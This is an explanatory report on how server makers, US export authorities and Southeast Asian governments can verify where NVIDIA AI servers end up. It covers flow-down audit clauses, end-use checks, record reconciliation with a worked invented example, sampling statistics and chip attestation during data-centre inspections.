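A contract generally binds only the companies that signed it. Suppose a server maker sells 50 servers to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller in Singapore, which sells them to a company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The maker's audit clause binds the distributor, which no longer has the servers. To get the right to inspect them in Johor, the maker needs the distributor to put the same clause in its contract with the reseller, and to require the reseller to put it in the contract with the Johor company. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause.

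Even if everyone complies, the Johor company has made its promise to the reseller, not the maker. Whether the maker can enforce that promise depends on which country's law governs the contract. A Singapore statute lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract allows it or if the term is meant to benefit that outsider. Malaysian courts have traditionally refused such claims. A careful maker would therefore insist on being named in the clause as entitled to inspect, and on a governing law that lets it enforce the clause.

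If the reseller left the clause out, the Johor company can lawfully turn the inspector away. The maker may have a claim against the distributor, and the distributor against the reseller, but neither claim gets the inspector into the hall. The maker can refuse to supply that reseller again, which matters to a reseller with a business to protect. But a reseller that knows the servers are going to China has the most reason to leave the clause out.

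The maker can avoid much of this by having the end customer sign a short agreement with it before the servers ship. The two companies then have their own contract, whatever the reseller did. But a dishonest reseller can supply a front company's signature about as easily as a false name.

### Partner programmes, support and licences

NVIDIA and the larger server makers run partner programmes. Members accept the seller's rules in return for benefits such as technical help and better access to supplies, and the seller can change the rules for all members without renegotiating each sale. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported that NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power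 Disclosure* (2026), relying on the Financial Times, puts the limit at 49% of new business. That would be looser, since an operator could keep all its existing Chinese customers. Neither account mentions a right to count servers.

Members of partner programmes have a lot to lose. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL is one of NVIDIA's cloud partners, and its power subsidiary lost about an eighth of its market value in a few days of November 2026, while investors tried to work out how much it depended on the cloud company Megaspeed. A partner like that has good reason to cooperate with an audit. A private company that bought 50 servers from a small reseller has probably never joined a programme.

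Support terms reach further, because the customer comes to the maker for repairs. Before sending a part or an engineer, the maker can ask for the serial number and site address, regardless of the reseller's contract. The engineer sees the broken machine and perhaps the rest of the row. But the customer has agreed only to a repair, so an engineer who photographs neighbouring racks may be breaking the customer's rules unless the support terms allow it. A buyer that has already moved its servers to China is unlikely to call the maker.

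Licence conditions are binding under US law. BIS can make a licence conditional on the end customer's consent to inspection, and the EAR require the licence holder to tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. BIS enforces the condition with penalties and by refusing later licences. The server maker can't sue to enforce the condition, but it can show it to the customer and decline to ship until the customer agrees.

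This was of little use in Southeast Asia until November 2026, because ordinary sales there generally needed no licence. Even now, a new licence doesn't cover servers that arrived without one. For those, sellers have only the inspection rights, if any, in their original contracts.

### Landlords

If the customer rents space in a data centre, the landlord may also have to admit the inspector, even when the customer has agreed to the inspection. Data centres commonly ask visitors to register in advance, show identification and stay with an escort, and many ban cameras. This is mostly a matter of paperwork, since a tenant can normally bring in a guest. If the tenant refuses, the landlord usually has no right to unlock the tenant's cage (the fenced-off area it rents) for an inspector.

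A maker that distrusts its customer could ask the company that rents the customer data-centre space, but is unlikely to learn much. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that companies renting out space "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users" and that most data-centre operators are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients. He was explaining why Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China.

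Landlords can also complicate an audit by following government instructions. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in late November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). An evicted tenant has to move its servers, so an inspector who arrives a month later may find an empty cage and will need removal records to tell whether the tenant was evicted or diverted the servers.

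### Renters' secrets, personal data and security

A seller can count servers without anyone naming the renters. But since November 2026 the seller has also had to find out whether Chinese companies use the computing power, and operators' contracts often forbid them to name their clients unless the law requires it. That exception may not help with an operator in Malaysia, because the US rule obliges the American seller to ask but does not oblige the operator to answer under Malaysian law.

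In new contracts, the operator can add a term that lets it give suppliers the information they need for export-control checks. Adding such a term to an existing contract requires the renter's agreement, which a renter with something to hide will not give. Tan proposed a confidential reporting system through which the authorities could identify the affected data centres without exposing commercial secrets. The system would help a seller only if the government shared what it learned.

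Privacy is a weaker objection. An audit mostly collects facts about machines and companies, though the files may also contain shareholders' passports, visitor logs or camera footage. Malaysia and Singapore restrict sending personal data abroad. An operator can usually comply by blanking out details that the seller doesn't need, or by letting the inspector read the documents on site. The serial number on a company's server isn't personal data, so privacy law gives no reason to hide it.

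Security rules are a legitimate reason to limit inspections. Operators that rent computing power to banks or government agencies promise to keep outsiders off the machines, and an inspector who plugs in a laptop to read a serial number might be able to reach a renter's data. The operator's own staff can run the check while the inspector watches, which protects the data but requires the inspector to trust the people being inspected.

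### How US officials arrange a check abroad

BIS can check buyers and goods itself through visits it calls end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the buyer before BIS decides on the licence, to see whether the company is real and could use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are there. Export control officers at some US embassies and consulates make many of these visits, and agents travelling from the United States make others.

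US officials have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so they can inspect servers there only if the host government allows the visit and the company lets them in. They arrange visits through the embassy, and some host governments send an official of their own. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and accompanies the US officials, so they cannot make surprise inspections.

BIS cannot force a government to allow end-use checks, but according to a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *new export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to china*, the United States has made clear that it may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent such checks. Under the policy that BIS announced in October 2022, a company whose government prevents a check has 60 days before it may go on the Unverified List, and another 60 before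 it may go on the Entity List. A company on the Unverified List has to promise to cooperate with end-use checks before it can receive even goods that need no licence. BIS can therefore get the same consent that a seller would put in an audit clause. The policy is hard on companies that would allow checks but whose governments won't.

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries whose governments tolerate evasion of the rule could face US import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system.

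Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November 2026 that the government can facilitate US checks on companies there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. US officials had already carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed in June 2025. Five days before Wong spoke, however, Singaporean authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the US in their own 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

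Malaysia's offer was narrower. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that US authorities "can always check with the government for us to confirm", as The Vanguard USA reported. Taken literally, this offers the government's confirmation but no access to the data hall. The government also had little information to give. On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

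### The Data Center Validated End User programme

For two years BIS had a programme that dealt with most of these obstacles in advance. In October 2024 it opened the validated end-user programme to data centres. Under the terms in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data centre accepted inspection and regular reporting in exchange for advance approval.

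In its application, the operator had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it, and disclose its dealings with companies on US blacklists. It described its guards, network and staff access, and how much computing power each use would need. Its government had to assure the US government that the technology would be used safely and securely. The operator also had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who would look for misuse of the computing power as well as missing hardware.

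After approval, the operator reported to BIS every six months on:

- its current inventory of the controlled goods
- when each item had arrived and who had received it
- how it was using the computing power
- who its customers were and what they did

The data centre operator could not transfer servers to anyone else in the country, but it could move them to another of its own approved sites. The seller only had to obtain a certification from the data centre before the first shipment and keep it on file, and did not need inspection rights.

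The programme had little to offer Southeast Asia at the time because it covered only countries where AI chips already needed a licence, apart from those under a US arms embargo. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor could buy the chips without a licence, so it had no reason to let American officials in. According to Mondaq, the AI Diffusion Rule would have split the programme into "universal" and "national" versions, but BIS never enforced the rule.

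The November 2026 rule removed the programme while introducing a licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours that would have made the programme useful. The remaining general programme is a poor substitute, since in 2024 it applied only to India and China. Something like advance approval remains for the United Arab Emirates, where Holland & Knight note an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

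BIS can still write the same duties into individual licences. This gives it closer control over each sale and avoids a faster approval route that an approved data centre might abuse. But a licence condition normally covers only the goods on that licence, so a data centre supplied by three server makers may have several sets of conditions and no single, complete inventory for an inspector to check.

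### What buyers in China must show

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for selling the H200 and similar chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to give BIS a description of the buyer's customer checks and physical security, and to list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Venezuela or Macau. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that no undisclosed user will receive the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on the chips, unless BIS agrees.

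| | Data Center Validated End User, 2024 to 2026 | Chip sales to China, from January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who answers to BIS | The data centre, which certifies its compliance and reports; companies reexporting to it also report | The exporter, using information from the buyer |
| Visits by US officials | The data centre agrees in advance | No stated duty to admit them |
| Inventory after delivery | Every six months | None |
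| Customers | Current and potential customers, updated every six months | Remote users from eight named places, in the application |
| Independent test | None | A US laboratory, before export |

The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It tests a sample it chooses from the batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. Its certificate does not help locate the chips after they leave the country.

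BIS added that it would routinely confirm the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate". That could include a visit, but a visit in China needs Beijing's agreement. On paper, a data centre in a friendlier country had to accept more inspection than a buyer in China does. The difference makes some sense, because an inspector in Johor is mainly worried that the servers will go to China, and in this case BIS has allowed them to. The remaining worry is who uses them, particularly whether the Chinese military does, and the conditions are mostly about that. But the conditions are weak, because the exporter is passing on the buyer's own description of its checks, and no one has to visit to see whether the buyer carries them out.

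### Malaysia's permit and its disclosure plan

Unlike sellers, host governments can enter data centres under their own laws. So far Malaysia has mainly regulated chips leaving the country. Since July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or shipping them through it, has needed a permit. Malaysia requires no licence to import the chips, and its regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

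A permit system catches only honest and careless exporters, because a smuggler who declares the servers as something else never applies. It also doesn't cover a sale between two companies in Malaysia, since the servers cross no border, although US law treats the sale as a transfer. Without a record of imports, customs can't easily notice that servers have left. On 12 November Johari said that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them. Later that month, in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he said he had yet to see documents showing this and that investigators would examine shipping manifests.

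By his account, 55 of the 117 approved projects were already operating. He plans to collect the missing records through a law requiring data centres to disclose their operators and locations, the number of chips they import and the electricity they use. He has since said that the requirement will cover only chips subject to US export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

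Electricity use is a rough check on how many servers are in a hall. A hall drawing half its usual power may have lost half its servers, or the servers may be idle. The Vanguard USA cites Tom's Hardware as saying it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone, but a sudden and lasting drop would still be a good reason to visit. The minister has not said whether operators must report serial numbers, which matters much more. Without them, a total of 400 chips would look the same if the operator had swapped the newest ones for older ones.

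Johari has also not said whether officials would inspect the sites. Malaysian agencies already visit data centres, including those where Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is a tenant. The trade ministry described such visits as regular monitoring and warned that they do not clear a company. A seller should therefore be careful about accepting a customer's claim that the government has already visited.

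Johari has also asked Washington for a list of the companies importing NVIDIA's chips. BIS should soon be able to compile one, at least for new shipments, from licence applications and the monthly reports on American buyers. Server makers could provide much of the information on earlier shipments from their sales records, if their contracts allow them to share it.

### Singapore's fraud prosecution

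Singapore does not enforce US export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to sellers. The fraud case its law minister described in March 2025 concerns about $390 million of servers, and the allegedly misled companies include Asus, Dell and Supermicro. In *Nvidia chips case*, Chua (2026) reported new charges in July 2026 against four companies and several people, and the seizure of assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars. By November the police had charged five people and six companies.

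A buyer's written statement is worth having even if it gives the seller no right to inspect, because prosecutors need to identify a false representation and a vague order form may not contain one. A signed statement that names the end customer, gives the installation address and promises not to resell contains specific representations that they could show to be false.

Aperia International, which the police accuse of misleading the server makers, sold the 917 servers to two firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Neither firm had promised the makers anything, so an audit clause between Dell and Aperia would not have bound them. Prosecutors still charged both with acquiring the proceeds of crime, and CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reported that they charged one of the firms' officers with consenting to it.

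The type of the 917 servers is less certain. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts their total value at more than $100 million. If the total was close to that figure, each server was worth about $109,000 on average, which is low for an eight-chip H100 server. The authorities say only that the equipment may have contained NVIDIA chips. The officer and the two firms are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

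## Building the list of servers to be checked

Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present in a data hall only if they have a record of which chips should be there. An inspector who counts 184 working AI servers, for example, has found them all if the customer bought 184, but 66 are missing if it bought 250. Avellar and Grunewald allow one exception, which is that an inspector who has only a rough idea that a customer bought a very large number of chips, and finds a building that could not hold them, has probably found a violation even without a list.

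The list should come from the sellers' records, not the customer's. A customer that has sold 40 servers to China can leave them out of its own inventory, and an auditor working from that inventory will find every listed machine in place. The auditor should also collect the customer's inventory before showing it the sellers' list, because a customer that has seen the list can write an inventory to match.

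### Records from the factory to the rack

The list starts at the factory, where the maker can record the serial numbers of each server and the eight chips inside it. Later documents add places, dates and names.

| Record | What it adds | Who has it | Do US rules require them to keep it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build record | Server number and chip numbers | Server maker | Yes, if it concerns an export, but no rule tells the maker to create it |
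| Order, invoice, packing list | Buyer, quantity, price | Both sides of each sale | Yes for the US export, less clearly for later sales abroad |
| Export filing | Quantity and declared recipient | Exporter, its freight forwarder, US government | Yes |
| Air waybill (the airline's shipping document) | Sender, receiver, contents | Airline, forwarder, sender, receiver | Yes for the US export |
| Receiving log | Date of arrival and what arrived | Reseller's warehouse or end customer | No specific duty |
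| Rack map | The slot where each server stands | Operator | No |
| Repair and replacement records | Numbers that have changed | Maker's support department, operator | In some cases, such as spare parts sent under a licence exception |

Invoices are a poor guide to location, as NVIDIA's Singapore billing showed, and export filings are better. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its forwarder files the shipment details electronically with the government and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can read the filings but the public can't, so an outside auditor has to get copies from the exporter. A server built in Taiwan and shipped straight to Singapore has no US filing.

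BIS's records would be of limited help because they show the total that exporters have shipped to a customer, who may since have moved or sold some of it. Only data centres in the abolished validated end-user programme had to report their current inventory.

BIS's *Part 762*, the recordkeeping part of the EAR, requires a company to keep contracts, correspondence, financial records and any other records it makes or obtains of a covered transaction. It must keep them for five years after the export or the last resale or diversion it knows about, whichever is later. A maker that ships a server in May 2025 and learns that it was resold in August 2028 must therefore keep the records until August 2033.

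The rules require a company to keep any serial numbers it has recorded, but except for firearms, they do not require it to record them. Part 762 lists the serial number of an exported rifle among the records to keep, but it has no such entry for an AI server, which may cost a quarter of a million dollars. A company that stores its documents as digital images must be able to find them by party, country or document number, but it need not be able to search them by serial number. A company could therefore comply fully and still struggle to tell an auditor who bought a particular server.

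US agencies can also ask for documents under the export-filing regulations. As quoted in C.H. Robinson's *Recent Trade & Tariff Perspectives*, a logistics company's bulletin, the regulations require every party to the export to supply invoices, orders, packing lists and shipping documents if asked within five years. The foreign buyer counts as a party, but a company that later buys the servers from it does not.

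### Reconciling an order of 250 servers

In an invented example, a server maker in California sells 250 eight-chip servers (2,000 chips) in May 2025. It flies 150 to reseller A and 100 to reseller B, both in Singapore. Both resellers name the same end customer, a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Johor, so the sale needs no licence. The maker audits the order in December 2026.

The auditor first compares the build records and export filings, which each cover 250 servers, with the flight's air waybills, which cover only 249. The missing server has a separate waybill dated eight days later because the airline left one crate behind.

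Reseller A produces an invoice for 150 servers sold to the cloud company. The cloud company's receiving log has 150 matching entries, except that one serial number is not on the maker's list. Two of its digits are swapped, and correcting them gives the one serial number on the maker's list that was missing from the log. The rack map accounts for 130 of these servers. Another 18 are still boxed in the company's warehouse because the hall doesn't have enough power for them yet. The other two are at the maker's repair centre. If the maker sends back different machines, someone has to change the serial numbers on the list.

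Reseller B has invoices for only 60 servers sold to the cloud company. It sold the other 40 to a dealer in Kuala Lumpur, although it had named the cloud company as the end customer for all 100. The cloud company can show 54 of its 60 on the rack map. It says it moved the other six to a second site and has a transfer form, but it can't find a receiving log from that site.

| Where the records lead | Servers | Chips | What the auditor needs next |
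| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racks in Johor | 184 | 1,472 | A count on site |
| Boxes in the warehouse | 18 | 144 | Permission to open them |
| Maker's repair centre | 2 | 16 | The maker's own confirmation |
| Cloud company's second site | 6 | 48 | That site's receiving log and a check of the machines |
| Dealer in Kuala Lumpur | 40 | 320 | The dealer's buyer |
| Total | 250 | 2,000 | |

There may be a legitimate reason the servers are still in boxes. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that data centres often leave servers in boxes for weeks or months, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. But these have been in boxes for a year and a half, a long time to leave expensive machines idle. A correctly labelled box might also be empty, so the auditor should ask to open some.

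The 40 servers sold to the dealer are the most serious gap. The cloud company may have cut its order and left reseller B with a surplus, but then B should have a cancellation and an invoice from around the same date. If B can't produce them, the maker has a false end-user statement on file and a red flag to resolve before it sells to B again.

The auditor can also compare the chips. A software inventory of the 184 installed servers lists 27 chip numbers that are not in the maker's build records. Some mismatches are normal because chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the number of replacements to expect among the installed chips over 18 months is:

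1,472 × 0.0045 × 1.5 ≈ 10

The maker's repair records account for 11 of the 27, which is close to this estimate. The other 16 chips are in two servers, eight in each, and nobody has a repair record for either. A technician may have replaced the whole board that holds the eight chips, or someone may have sold the original chips and put in others. The auditor needs the repair invoice and evidence of where the old boards went. Even for an ordinary replacement, the list should record what happened to the old chip, because a chip that the customer reported as failed but never sent back may still work.

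Reconciling this one order took records from four companies, and the trail still stopped at a fifth. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip this way and propose tracing a random sample through the whole chain. Here, 20 servers picked at random from the maker's list of 250 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the dealer's 40. A sample from the cloud company's inventory would include none of them, because the 40 are not on it.

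All of this assumes the documents are genuine. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because companies can forge papers or hide behind obscure ownership structures, and they expect the checks to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. In the example, reseller B gave the auditor a truthful invoice, but a more careful smuggler would have forged one showing 100 servers sold to the cloud company. Unless the two companies were working together, the auditor could still have caught the forgery, because the cloud company's receiving log would have listed only 60.

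### Why the trail thins after the first resale

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, but he later told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He said the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". In the invented order, that would be the dealer in Kuala Lumpur, because NVIDIA sold to the maker, the maker to reseller B, and B to the dealer.

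Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* quotes his explanation that the supply chain is "very complicated and very vast", with "all sorts of leakages" along the way.

Huang has an interest in describing the chain as too complicated to follow, because NVIDIA's liability for a resale depends on what it knew. His description is accurate, but the chain's length did not always stop NVIDIA from checking. It sent staff to a Malaysian site to inspect Megaspeed's servers, and Huang said they got the impression that the company "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang's account of the visit is hard to reconcile with his claim in November that NVIDIA had counted every chip there, unless he meant a different visit or a count of unopened boxes.

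Records of where servers go become less complete further down the supply chain, partly because nobody has to report serial numbers back to the maker. Resellers also have a commercial reason to hide their customers from the server maker, which could otherwise sell to them directly. The maker has little legal reason to press for the customers' names.

BIS has legal authority over foreign resellers but fewer ways to enforce it. If a company in the United States refuses to produce its records, BIS can issue a subpoena and the Commerce Department can ask a court to enforce it. Part 762 also requires foreign companies covered by its recordkeeping rules to produce records on request, but it provides no subpoena for them. BIS can threaten to cut them off from American goods, but that won't deter a dealer that has already closed. Avellar and Grunewald therefore consider document checks practical only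 for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg traced a server rack from China back to its maker, in a story The Straits Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered as collateral a GB300 NVL72, one of NVIDIA's 72-chip Blackwell racks. Shipping these racks to China has always required a US licence. The loan documents, which went to Chinese regulators that month, listed the rack's serial number and gave its location as a Shanghai data centre.

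Bloomberg's reporters typed the number into a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte of Taiwan and gave a model name that matched Gigabyte's version of the rack. They then gave Gigabyte the number and asked who it had sold the rack to, and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy, and said it complies with applicable laws.

The number therefore identified the first seller and the product, but not the first buyer or anyone after it. Gigabyte may have lawfully sold the rack to a company outside China. An auditor with access to Gigabyte's sales records might trace the rack one or more sales further than Bloomberg did, depending on how many resellers were involved. The borrower says it is a service provider to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware there.

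The rack's location comes from the loan documents, and borrowers sometimes pledge things they don't have. The database can't rule this out, because anyone who had seen a real rack could have copied its number. But a typing error is unlikely to have produced a number belonging to exactly the right model, and a bank lending that much had good reason to check that the rack existed.

Other machines at the same site were harder to trace. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed 32 servers with H200 chips. Their model names began with a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers. Gigabyte could probably say which customers bought that model, but not which of them bought these 32.

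Bloomberg also found a trade record from May 2025, two months before Malaysia began to require export permits for such chips. Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The goods were declared as "storage chassis" (housings for data-storage equipment), but under the product code for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, so there were about 42 of them. That price is far too high for a storage chassis and within the range for a server with H100 or H200 chips, but the actual contents are not publicly known.

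An American server maker would never have received that document, because it concerned a flight between two other countries, but the method is useful for the documents an auditor does have. The description of the goods is the easiest thing to falsify. The code, unit price and weight can also indicate an AI server, and a smuggler who changes one detail may forget to change the others.

### A central registry of chips

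If BIS had a register of serial numbers and owners, its staff could have looked up the Shanghai rack and seen the last company that reported having it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reported a similar proposal, made in June 2025 by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for a New American Security. They wanted BIS to consider collecting "much more detailed information" on where controlled chips are and who owns them, partly through a new notification requirement. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald proposed a central registry run by BIS. Its staff could check reports from different companies for inconsistencies and look for patterns of diversion.

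The registry would have to cover resales abroad as well as exports from the United States. If it covered only exports, it would list all 250 servers in the invented order under two resellers in Singapore, when most were in Johor. Avellar and Grunewald accept that wider coverage needs cooperation from foreign resellers and governments, and that this may not be feasible everywhere.

An honest reseller would report its sale to the registry, but a dishonest one could name a front company as the buyer, as it can now on an end-user statement. If it reported nothing, the registry would at least still list its own name beside the missing servers. Under the licence requirement of November 2026, BIS can refuse a licence to a company with unexplained entries, which gives it more leverage over such resellers in Southeast Asia. Malaysia's government might also cooperate, since it wants a list of chip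 importers itself.

Congress may soon let BIS set up a registry. Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill and let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user. The Secretary could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making, selling, distributing, exporting or physically securing the chips, which might include data centre landlords as well as resellers. The amendment would allow the registry without requiring it, so BIS might never build one.

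The power to demand information may not cover older servers, because it applies to chips "being exported, re-exported, or in-country-transferred". For example, it may not cover a server that reached Johor in 2025 and has not changed hands since. However, another clause lets the Secretary verify the ownership and location of chips that have already left the United States.

Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg, 4 December 2026) that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the final defence package. The bills had changed little during the negotiations, according to Eastland. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

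## Visiting the data centre and counting the servers

According to the records in the invented order, 184 of the 250 servers are in racks in Johor. An inspector can go there and see whether the machines exist. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection among the most effective checks on where AI chips are, though also among the most invasive. The value of a visit depends largely on what the inspector does in the hall, because a chassis, a sticker, a sealed box and a host's cooperation can all be faked fairly easily.

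### Before the visit

Before the visit, the customer should send the inspector its inventory with serial numbers, rack map, receiving logs, end-use statement and any licence. The inspector compares these with the sellers' list and notes any entries that look odd. The rack map is the most useful document during the visit because the customer has already stated which slot each server is in. If the map shows a server in rack 9 but the host leads the inspector to rack 30, the inspector should ask who moved it and when.

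Avellar and Grunewald also want the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspector. They are responding to the March 2026 indictment of three people linked to Supermicro. By their account of it, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. An inspector can guard against this by calling the firm on its published number, not one the visitor supplies, and by checking identity documents at the door. It also helps to have one of the landlord's staff present, since the landlord did not buy the servers and can confirm who the tenant's people are.

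Deciding how much warning to give is harder. Avellar and Grunewald would allow both scheduled and unannounced visits, depending on the risk and the customer's record. Inspectors can rarely arrive at a data centre completely unannounced, because visitors have to register and the seller usually needs the customer's consent. But they can give a day or two of notice and wait until they arrive to say which servers they will check.

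Short notice makes staging harder. If relabelling a replica takes ten minutes, two people would need about four weeks to relabel 2,000. Short notice helps less against a customer that has already relabelled its replicas. Prosecutors allege that some of the replicas staged for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 were used again for a later Commerce Department inspection. The inspector should therefore ask the landlord for delivery records and camera footage from the previous weeks. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors published surveillance images that they say show two men preparing the replicas.

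If a customer has two sites, the seller should send an inspector to each on the same day. Otherwise the customer could truck servers from one site to the other overnight and have them counted twice.

### Choosing servers at random

If one check takes five minutes, checking 184 servers takes about 15 hours, so two inspectors can finish in a day. A hall with 2,000 servers would take them more than two working weeks, so they check a random sample instead.

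Suppose a share f of the servers on the list is missing. A server picked at random is present with probability 1 − f, and n servers picked at random are all present with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that the sample includes at least one gap is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 5% missing, 59 checks bring the chance of finding a gap to 95%. The formula slightly understates this chance because it lets the inspector pick the same server twice. A real inspector doesn't, so each server found in place makes the next check a little more likely to find a gap. In a hall of 2,000 servers with 100 missing, the chance of finding no gap is 1,900/2,000 for the first check, times 1,899/1,999 for the second, and so on. The product falls below 5% at the 58th check. If only 20 servers are missing, it takes 277 checks.

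| Servers on the list | Checks for a 95% chance of noticing 5% missing | Checks for a 95% chance of noticing 1% missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 51 | 155 |
| 2,000 | 58 | 277 |
| 20,000 | 59 | 296 |

For large customers, the size of the hall has little effect on how many servers the inspector needs to check, so sampling saves the most work at the biggest sites. For a small customer, the inspector may as well count every server.

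It is easy to overstate what a clean sample shows. If 58 servers picked from 2,000 are all in place, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% are missing, but 5% is 100 servers, worth perhaps $25 million. A seller that wants to detect a loss of 20 servers with the same confidence needs nearly five times as many checks.

The arithmetic also holds only if the inspector chooses servers at random from the sellers' list, using the inspector's own device. A customer that learns the choice the evening before needs only 58 servers to pass. Even on the day, the inspector should reveal each serial number only after finishing the previous check, and should ask the operator not to move equipment until the visit ends.

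Some of the chosen servers will be unavailable, perhaps because a renter is in the middle of a long computation. The inspector should record each of these as unverified and return to it before leaving, rather than check the machine next to it. If substitutes were allowed, a customer could make an excuse for every missing server in the sample, and the inspection would never show any missing.

The inspector should also work in the other direction, as accountants do when they count stock, by picking 20 machines on the floor and looking for their serial numbers in the sellers' list. This catches servers that the customer has borrowed to fill the racks, since their numbers will usually belong to another customer's order. A mismatch may be innocent if the customer bought from several server makers, but the customer should then be able to produce the invoice.

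### Reading the numbers and running the machine

An inspector who doesn't open the machine or switch it on can read only the serial number on the chassis, which is the easiest one to copy. A new sticker is cheap, and a customer that once owned the real server knows exactly what the original sticker looked like. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking labels for signs of tampering, such as lifted edges or old glue, though a careful forger can avoid both.

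The server's management software reports the chassis and chip numbers. This is better than a sticker because an empty chassis cannot report anything. But smugglers have reportedly altered these numbers too, so an inspector who reads one off a screen is trusting whoever set up the software.

The third option is attestation, in which each chip proves its identity with a built-in secret key, and nobody can copy the proof from a photograph. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirming with attestation from powered-on chips, though they note that this takes more time and resources.

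| | Label on the chassis | Number reported by software | Attestation by the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the server have to be running? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it work on boxed servers? | Yes, after opening the box | No | No |
| What could defeat it? | A copied or moved sticker | Altered software | A link to a genuine chip somewhere else |
| What should the inspector do about that? | Use it only to choose what to test further | Compare all nine numbers with the build record | Disconnect the server from the network first |
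| What does a good result establish? | Somebody had the right label | Probably a working server of that type | The chip is genuine and is the one that answered |

Attestation also works where security rules bar the inspector from connecting their own equipment to the machines. The inspector can write down a random number, ask an employee to type it in, then take the chip's response away and verify it on another computer. This lets the employee see everything the inspector does, without requiring the inspector to trust the employee's screen. The network cable should be unplugged during the check, because a dishonest operator could otherwise forward the number to a real chip in another country.

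The inspector still has to match the attestation result with the build record, because a genuine H100 from another customer's order will also pass. Attestation identifies the chip but not the chassis, so a chassis with the right label and the wrong eight chips would need explaining. Ordinary repairs also cause this mismatch, as with the 27 unfamiliar chip numbers in the invented order.

Measuring power use is a cruder but often quicker test. A server draws much less power when idle than at full load, and many racks have their own meters, so the inspector can ask the operator to run a heavy job on one rack for a few minutes and watch the reading. If the rack holds four H100 servers, the reading should climb towards 40 kilowatts. A rack of empty chassis would show almost no increase. The test cannot replace attestation, because an electric heater could produce the same reading and older AI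 servers would produce part of the increase.

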